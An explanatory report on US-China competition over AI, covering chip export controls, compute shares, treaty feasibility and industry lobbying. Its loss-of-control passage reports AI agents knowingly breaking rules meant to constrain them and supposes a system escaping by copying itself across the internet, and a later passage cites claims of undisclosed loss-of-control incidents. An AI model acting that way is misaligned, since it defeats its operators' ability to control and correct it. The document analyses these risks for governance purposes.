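# Great-power competition over AI and the prospects for international agreement on biological and other AI-enabled risks

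## The actors, the risks and the kinds of agreement

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence is the rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems, control the inputs needed to build them and shape the rules for their use. The rivalry affects other countries too, because the same systems can help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, armies can fight with them, and their makers may lose control of them. The usual argument for international agreement is that a government that regulates only its own companies remains exposed to risks from companies elsewhere. Agreement is difficult because the two countries whose consent matters most both treat AI as a source of national power, and because a few private companies own the systems that an agreement would have to govern.

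### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write prose, fix software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow system does a single job. The definition sets no fixed size because the frontier moves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, also uses a definition based on capability, with no threshold. But it includes specialised models at the top of their field and agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

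Legislators want something they can count, so they tend to use compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run AI models. The European Union's AI Act labels general-purpose models a "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. South Korean and Chinese rules use a reference point nearer 10^26, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

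A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them over billions or trillions of examples to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a first stage that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a second in which developers refine the result for particular uses. So a developer needs chips, electricity, data and skilled people, and usually access to a cloud provider. It also needs a lot of money, which, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out, it must spend before anyone knows what the model will earn.

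*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, sets out what AI development costs. Chips and related hardware account for roughly half to two-thirds of the total, and research staff for most of the rest. The hardware and energy cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A 2026 training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections for late 2027 are one to three billion per model. But the cost of matching an older frontier model falls quickly. By 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model for a few million dollars, when the original had cost tens of millions to train. Any agreement therefore has to deal with both the few developers who can afford to lead and the many who can afford to follow a few years behind.

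So far, only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026). American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading ones, and the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, UN News (2026) reported. Which country is ahead depends on how models are counted. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, uses a generous sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025 and attributes 79 to Chinese organisations and 68 to American ones. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its AI Index, counts only "notable" models and puts the United States ahead by 59 to 35. These counts reveal little about quality. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate that American models lead Chinese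 ones by about seven months.

How a company releases a model matters nearly as much as how capable it is. Most American frontier models are available only as a service that runs on the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse, refuse requests, fix faults or close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. This benefits researchers, as well as countries that could never pay for a training run. But as Bengio and colleagues explain, users can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer can never recall the copies. They estimate that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. A rule that restricts access to a service therefore delays access to a given capability by only months, unless the rule also covers open releases.

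### Three sources of danger

It helps to sort the dangers by who causes them, because that determines whom an agreement has to restrain.

One risk is that individuals or groups will use AI to cause biological harm. The concern is uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available tools. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The danger crosses borders when someone in one country uses a model from another, and again if a pathogen spreads. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, places its ban on states, but the culprits here are private individuals or groups. Hardly any government would gain from an epidemic they started, so the natural agreement is one in which each state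 polices its own territory by making companies test models before release, having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, and passing on warnings.

Cyberattacks fit that pattern less well. They routinely cross borders, and AI helps with them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. But both criminals and state-associated attackers use these tools. A government may sincerely want to keep them from criminals while still using them itself, so an agreement on cyber misuse will probably have to cover only criminal use.

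Governments that sign an agreement on military AI are also the ones that might violate it. Each side's gains threaten the other, so an agreement must be reciprocal, which requires some way of comparing forces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI cannot easily be counted the way planes and missiles were, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. They also fear that automation will shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that a nuclear power may let a machine make launch decisions, although several have given assurances that they will not. Rules of conduct may be easier to agree on than limits on quantity. Examples include keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches and setting up an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government can warn another of a serious AI event.

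Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones. Rendall and colleagues, writing later in 2026, cite investigations of AI agents that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. A system that escaped could copy itself across the internet, so the developer's nationality would protect nobody. As in the biological case, no government wants this outcome, but each may want the speed that makes it more likely, and the least cautious developer sets the level of risk for everyone. An agreement would have to cover training, before any release, and bind everyone near the frontier.

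These categories overlap, since a government can misuse a biological model and a military system can escape its operators' control. Still, they help explain the consensus that commentators now detect between Washington and Beijing. Agreement seems to come most easily on dangers for which governments would mainly have to restrain someone else. GCSP's list of four risks includes cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift, mass manipulation and uncontrollable systems, but not ordinary military use. The World Internet Conference acknowledges military applications but sets them aside.

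### Instruments and forums

A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, which means formally consenting to it after signing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which sorts international instruments by legal force, lists one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and eighteen countries and the European Union have signed it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). A framework convention sets out broad duties and leaves the detail to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. The AI convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so even full ratification would leave most of the dangers above unaddressed.

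Political declarations state shared aims but create no legal duties. Examples include the statements from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Such declarations can still shape law, as when the EU took its legal definition of an AI system from the OECD.

Technical standards are agreed methods for tasks such as testing a model or managing risk. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish them, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Voluntary company commitments are promises by AI developers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document setting out how the company will manage risks as its models improve. These commitments apply directly to the companies that train the models, whereas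 a treaty does so only through national law, but a company can usually change its own commitments.

Domestic law that applies abroad partly substitutes for all of these, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes it in its survey of how states and firms govern AI globally. The number of documents is a poor measure of how much they require. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force.

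A bilateral forum joins two states, as in the 2026 meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. A minilateral forum is a small, chosen group such as the G7, and a multilateral forum is open to many or all states. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the new body that China has proposed, notes that a group of like-minded states can write tighter rules but leaves others out. WAICO takes the opposite approach, on the expectation that many governments will prefer an organisation that requires only that its members be sovereign.

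### What makes an agreement feasible

An agreement is feasible only if states would sign it, compliance could be checked, it would cover the actors who matter, and it could keep pace with the technology. People often call an agreement feasible when they mean only that governments might sign it, which is too weak a standard.

A government signs an agreement when it expects to do better inside it than outside, and it will want a way to leave if that expectation proves wrong. Finke found that arms control and environmental treaties mostly specify how a dissatisfied member may withdraw, rather than when the treaty has served its purpose. The decision to sign also depends on how much states fear the danger. They accepted international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have thought an affront to sovereignty, because they believed the danger was grave.

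Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Most proposed treaties regulate compute because large training runs need buildings, chips and power, which can be observed. Copied weights and better algorithms are much harder to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats assurance against secret projects as a central purpose of the agreement.

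**Would it cover the actors who matter?** The same draft estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that without global enforcement, the next closest actor would undermine a deal between the two countries, probably in a couple of years. Which actors matter depends on the danger. For loss of control, they are those who can train frontier models. For biological misuse, they include anyone who releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model, even one well behind the leaders. An agreement can also gather signatures and still leave out much of the world. As of July 2025, no country of the Global Majority, roughly the developing world, had signed the Council of Europe convention, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

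A treaty that limits training compute could quickly become outdated. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that rate held, the compute needed would halve three times in two years. A developer could then match a model trained at a treaty limit of 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the limit, without breaking the rules. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review therefore include provisions for revision, ranging from a yearly conference to a reassessment every couple of months. Construction is also fast, with the quickest frontier data centre to date taking around four months to build.

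Meeting one of these tests can make another harder to meet. Intrusive inspection makes cheating harder, but it also makes governments less willing to sign. A small group of states can agree quickly, but its agreement leaves out more of the people who could do harm. A limit can keep up with the technology if an expert body can lower it at short notice, but governments are reluctant to give such a body that power over them.

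### The crowding-out claim

Scientific-community governance means rules, restraint or authoritative risk assessment that researchers organise themselves, based on their expertise rather than on office or ownership. The crowding-out claim is that the power of states and firms reduces the influence scientists would otherwise have over AI governance.

In the strongest version of the argument, scientists have no formal power, so their influence depends on being able to check claims for themselves and on people on different sides believing the results. A company that owns the model, the chips and the usage records decides who may run the experiment, which makes independent checking harder. Rival governments have reason to keep their own findings secret and to suspect each other's, so results are less likely to be believed on both sides. Many of the best-placed experts also work for the companies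 they would have to judge. A danger could therefore be real, and most researchers could suspect it, without any independent body being able to demonstrate it in time for governments to act.

Some of the premises are well supported. United Nations University, summarising the 2026 AI Index, puts industry's share of notable models above 90 per cent and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts about some of their largest systems. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems, even if they are formally free to do so. This evidence shows that scientists depend on industry, but not yet that they have been crowded out, which would mean that they would have had more say with less concentration or less rivalry. If scientists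 never had much say over powerful technologies, concentration and rivalry can't have reduced it by much.

Two large scientific assessments that appeared during the rivalry are weak evidence against the claim. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which had an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. The United Nations (2026) now has a panel of 40 scientists and experts who serve independently of any government or company. The evidence is weak because governments commissioned both assessments and neither can compel anyone to act. Much stronger evidence would be a government or company giving up something it wanted on the advice of an independent assessment. Evidence for the claim would be a ministry ignoring the kind of advice it followed before competition intensified, or a company withdrawing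 access after an unwelcome result.

Many real cases will be harder to classify. When developers added biological safeguards in 2025, they owned the models and decided how to respond to the results of expert testing. But the testing did change how they released their products, which looks like governance by scientists.

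## How governments compete for control of AI

Governments compete over AI mainly by controlling its inputs. Training a frontier model requires advanced chips, which very few companies can make. The United Nations panel lists steps in the supply chain where one company holds 80 per cent or more of the world market. They include the machines that print the finest circuits (ASML, in the Netherlands), the manufacture of leading chips (TSMC, in Taiwan) and the design of AI chips (Nvidia, in the United States). A government with authority over one of these companies can hold a rival back without building anything itself. China has no chip company in that position, but it dominates the production of several metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. China and its rivals have both used their control over supplies to hurt each other.

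### How a chip export control works

An export control is a government rule that bars or licenses the sale of goods or services to foreign buyers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls for AI chips, which cover chips above a performance threshold and the equipment for making them. BIS says the rules are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture its own, because of what it calls military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

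Since 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

A company that wants to sell such a chip applies to BIS, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Under a "presumption of denial" standard, they refuse nearly every application, whereas under "case-by-case" review an applicant that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. The rules also cover chips made abroad, such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

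A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, which leaves it less revenue for the next model. Limits on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep Chinese factories from making up the shortage. But a country short of chips can still concentrate those it has on one large training run, so export controls should reduce the number of experiments and users well before they prevent any single model from being trained.

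### From October 2022 to November 2026

The first US export rules on AI chips, in October 2022, cut China off from Nvidia's best chips of the time. They defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold an otherwise similar chip, the H800, to Chinese customers. A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rules to cover the H800.

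In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into licensing tiers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Allies and industry protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

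The United States then loosened its chip export policy. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A January 2026 rule moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. This made the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, the best chip a Chinese company could buy under licence.

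Chips licensed for sale to China were slow to arrive. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) cites congressional committee figures showing that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. In July a Commerce official testified that "very few" had arrived. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, but in November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

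The United States tightened its controls on China's access to AI chips in November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia and midterm elections in which Trump's party did badly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS then issued a rule that, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written.

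Earlier controls mostly restricted where chips could be sent, but the new rule also restricts who can use them remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The rule adds up the computing power of linked sites, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

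The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. US-headquartered companies are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the transactions. Stan notes another exemption for recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

Within two years, Washington had announced worldwide controls, dropped them, sold China a chip it had previously withheld and restricted China's access to chips abroad. This matters for any agreement because a government deciding whether to sign has to guess what the other side's policy will be in a year. Beijing has noticed the changes, and a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), said that American agencies have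 "different practices" and that China was being patient while the United States decided what to do.

### Where the controls leak

Some chips reach China illegally. Huang acknowledged to lawmakers that Nvidia chips had ended up there (Dent, *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*, 2026). The number is hard to establish. Nanos, Patel and Sherman, who analyse the chip industry, estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in *No Red Flags* (2026). If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips, about as many as the US government licensed in the six months to May 2026.

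China may gain more advanced compute by renting it overseas than by smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times. The forecast predates the November rule, which targets renting. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia never takes possession of them, and it is disputed whether this broke the earlier rules. BIS now makes claims about the legal status of past arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, nevertheless listed remote access with smuggling and the use of intermediaries as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen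 Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without having the rival's chips, through a method called distillation. It sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. The accusation comes from a competitor, but the method is well known and cheap. Chip controls barely affect distillation, because it requires only accounts. It is better for catching up than for overtaking, because someone else must build the stronger model first.

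More efficient training lets developers do more with a limited supply of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had used 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rules. It estimated that the run would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding research and failed attempts. Such gains do less to close the gap with American companies than they otherwise would, because DeepSeek published its methods and an American company with many more chips can use them too.

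### China's instruments

China's strongest lever is its supply of raw materials. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China introduced export controls on some of these metals in April 2025, widened the controls sharply in October, then paused the October measures for a year after Xi and Trump met, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts. Like American chip controls, the October rules covered goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value.

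In December 2024, Beijing separately banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in some kinds of chip. This ban is also suspended, and on 24 November 2026, days after Washington's new chip rule, Beijing extended the suspension, bringing it into line with the rest of the trade truce. A Chinese scholar quoted in the Straits Times describes this as keeping a switch for re-escalation. The pause on the October rare-earth rules lasts until 10 January 2027.

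These controls can become less effective over time, because each threat to use them gives other countries a reason to pay for mines and refineries that can eventually replace Chinese supply. American chip controls similarly give China a reason to build chip factories.

Beijing has been funding those factories for years. The third round of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Beijing also protects their market by discouraging, and at times blocking, purchases of American chips. In July 2026 the government moved to allow limited purchases of the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", while self-sufficiency remained the goal, according to analysts cited by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*. Even then, companies needed a Chinese import licence as well as an American export licence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import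 licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. So Beijing was steering its companies' American chips into overseas data centres months before Washington restricted what those data centres could do for Chinese customers.

Open-weight release is the other main instrument, though companies use it more than the state does. A Chinese developer short of chips would struggle to serve the whole world from its own data centres. If it publishes the weights, users abroad supply the computing power. The developer loses some revenue but gains users and engineers who build on its model, and it pushes down the price that American competitors can charge. The United Nations panel points out that buyers of an open-weight model can keep sensitive data in their own country and that the producer cannot withdraw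 access. The American government's strategy also encourages open models.

### What the official strategies ask for

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race that the United States and its allies must win. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure such as power stations and chip factories, and diplomacy and security. The first part is mostly about removing regulation. The third proposes selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they do not turn to China. It also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan includes safety measures that an international agreement could build on, such as government tests of frontier models for national security risks and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

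China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later, at a conference in Shanghai. The plan describes AI as a public good for humanity, names the United Nations as the main channel for governing it and promises developing countries help with infrastructure and training. It also supports open-source cooperation, shared safety standards and respect for national sovereignty. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, the cooperation organisation described earlier, at the same conference.

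The American plan is largely a domestic programme with a chapter on foreign policy, whereas China wrote its plan for foreign governments, so comparing the two doesn't show that one country wants to compete and the other to cooperate. China's domestic documents are more competitive than its plan for foreign governments. Its 2017 development plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The two governments are also competing for the same third countries, the United States by offering an American package and China by offering open models and a seat in a new organisation.

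### How large the American lead is

The most widely quoted measure of the American lead is the United Nations panel's split of computing power, given earlier: 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 10 per cent for the rest of the world. It covers the 500 largest known computing clusters in 2025, public and private, and assigns each to the country where it is located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same American and Chinese shares for March 2025 and describes the weaknesses of such data. China's share appears to have risen to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 before falling, but that peak may be an artefact of low coverage.

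The count includes only known clusters, so it omits any that a government or company hides. It also sorts clusters by location, regardless of who owns or uses them, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards the rest of the world. If rental was on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute, the 15 per cent figure understates what Chinese developers can use. The figures also predate the H200 sales and the construction of 2026.

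The gap between American and Chinese models is usually expressed in months. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index, then measures how long Chinese models take to match the level American models reached first. At the start of 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That agrees with Finke's figure, and roughly with the estimate in the draft treaty on superintelligence that a Chinese company would need six months to catch up during an American pause.

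Any such estimate depends on public models and public tests. It misses systems that companies keep for internal use, and it overstates the ability of a developer that has trained its models to do well on the tests or to imitate a rival's answers. The difference in ability also depends on the pace of progress, so a seven-month gap means more when progress is faster. A country whose best model is close behind may still be able to serve far fewer people with it, and a shortage of chips should reduce that capacity first.

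### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the export controls can argue that Beijing's efforts to ease a training bottleneck show that the bottleneck exists. They can also cite DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

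Huang takes the opposite view in the same article, arguing that restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, build a protected market. On this argument, every chip Nvidia cannot sell becomes an order for a Chinese competitor, which uses the money to improve, and the United States loses revenue and influence over Chinese developers. Both men have a commercial interest in the policy, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

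Who is right depends largely on how fast Chinese factories can expand without the best foreign machines. If they can expand quickly, export controls give them more customers and the American advantage soon disappears. Otherwise, selling American chips gives China computing power it could not have had without them. Huang's argument is also weakened by Beijing's protection of Huawei's market. Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 after Washington had allowed them, so American sales would not have kept Chinese customers loyal for long.

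Export controls have probably reduced the compute available to Chinese developers and made it more expensive, but those developers have still stayed within months of the frontier. It is much harder to tell whether the gap would have been smaller without controls, because nobody can observe how they would have done with unrestricted access to chips. Chinese companies could also buy the H800 legally until late 2023, and then rent or smuggle better chips, so there is more evidence about the effects of leaky controls than of strict ones.

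A seven-month delay may do a great deal to reduce the dangers in this report if the leading country uses the time to make its systems safer, but very little if it uses the time to go faster. Chip controls are also a poor defence against biological misuse, because an open-weight model well behind the most advanced ones may be enough for it.

### Superintelligence or wide use

People who describe the rivalry as a race often assume that both countries are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. American politicians and officials increasingly talk this way. Hendrix records that Scott told the Senate hearing the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner, and BIS announced its November rule as a limit on remote access to "American super intelligence technology".

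Chinese government documents focus more on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and public services. It targets more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Xi has called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. Some analysts conclude that Washington is racing against a country that is pursuing a different goal.

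Others point to the stated goals of Chinese companies. DeepSeek says it aims to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. The state finances and regulates these companies, and could back them far more heavily if it came to share their view. China also cannot get enough chips for the largest training runs, so its emphasis on applications may reflect present constraints more than settled preferences. The most defensible reading is that the Chinese state has so far put wide use of AI first, that some of its leading companies have not, and that these priorities could change quickly.

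How much China would give up in an agreement to limit AI depends on what Beijing wants from the technology. If it mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, it would give up little by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, provided it could still buy enough chips to run ordinary models. Chip controls make this bargain harder, because the same chips can train the largest models and run ordinary ones. If Beijing wants superintelligence, it would give up much more by accepting a cap, and Washington would have more reason to fear cheating. In either case, mistaken beliefs about the other side's goal can produce a race that neither government would otherwise have chosen.

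### What room other countries have

Few countries besides the United States and China can train a frontier model, but some control things that those two need. The European Union has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government has long refused to license exports of the company's most advanced machines to China. American controls on chipmaking depend on that cooperation. The EU's large market also gives its rules some force abroad. It is far behind in compute, and its planned AI "gigafactories", with around 100,000 advanced chips each, would bring it to a scale that American companies have already reached.

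The Gulf states have used their money, energy and land for data centres to bargain for chips. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Access depended partly on political alignment with the United States. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments to work with American companies.

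India offers engineers and a huge number of users. Its national AI programme, which began in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, subsidises chips for researchers and start-ups. That budget is comparable to the projected cost of training one frontier model in late 2027, so India's influence for now comes more from its market and diplomacy than from its own models.

Countries in South-East Asia have benefited from hosting data centres for both sides, but the November rule makes that harder. Stan reports that Malaysia and Singapore must now wait for American licences because of what some of their customers did, and that BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The United Nations panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.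 It suggests that they pool money, data, energy and talent, since developing AI may now require a coalition.

A government that expects Washington or Beijing to cut off its chips has good reason to prefer open-weight models, including ones whose safeguards anyone can remove. If the leading countries want it to accept limits on such models in an international agreement, they will probably have to promise it reliable access to an alternative.

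## How firms hold power over AI and its rules

A few companies have a say over AI's rules that no law gives them. They own the computers and the models, spend heavily on influencing lawmakers, and find out about new capabilities before anyone else. Governments can cut a company off from chips or customers, but they mostly learn what a new frontier model can do from the company that built it.

### Owning the models and knowing them first

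A company that offers its model only as a service can refuse requests and close accounts, so its terms of use work much like law for its customers. Customers who object have few competitors to turn to, because very few companies can afford to enter the market. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the planned spending of four American companies in 2026 at $650 billion, compared with $53 billion over three years for Alibaba.

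Regulators also depend on the owner's permission to examine an unreleased system, unless a law compels access. The United States has no such federal law.

A developer usually studies a new model for some time before releasing it, and until then outsiders know only what the company tells them. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that frontier companies hold most of the insight into models' strengths and weaknesses, which makes them "indispensable partners for states". An official writing a rule about AI that finds software flaws has to start from the developer's account of what its models can find. The developer chooses when to give that account and can suggest a remedy at the same time.

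In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. These groups want binding regulation, so they have reason to put the case strongly, but a senator who wanted to check their claim would have had to ask the companies for information about the incidents.

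### Influence on lawmakers

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums. It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Meta has launched two more super PACs. Some government officials also come from the industry. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, was a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon.

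Some companies draft legislation themselves. In October 2026, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress. The outside evaluators assessing each developer could have certified themselves. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have been required to consider the harm of allowing it. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and given Commerce no power to set safety standards later.

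Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Anthropic presents itself as the developer most willing to accept tough regulation, yet even its draft did much to protect developers from the regulator.

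### The race with China as a lobbying argument

Lobbyists in almost every campaign argue that if America regulates AI, China will win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced the argument's use from 2017 to 2025 in *When the Chips are Down* (2026), and one of them wrote the Transformer article as a companion to the paper. The article's evidence is mostly documentary, including newspaper adverts, essays, testimony to Congress, company submissions to government and officials' career histories. The article compares this evidence with Chinese policy documents and the views of China specialists.

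China's 2017 AI plan alarmed American defence and technology circles. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they argued for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. Under Joe Biden, the argument about competition with China was used most effectively by people who expected human-level AI soon and thought that whoever built it first would dominate for good. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several officials with links to Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Under Donald Trump, investors and chip companies cited the same competition to argue for deregulation and for selling American technology as widely as possible.

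The argument about competition with China has been used to support chip export controls, military contracts, faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI's submission to Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Lobbyists have also used the argument to block regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models before release. A campaign website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. A year later a Meta-funded group used the same argument against state AI laws in general. Responsible Statecraft reports that Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China.

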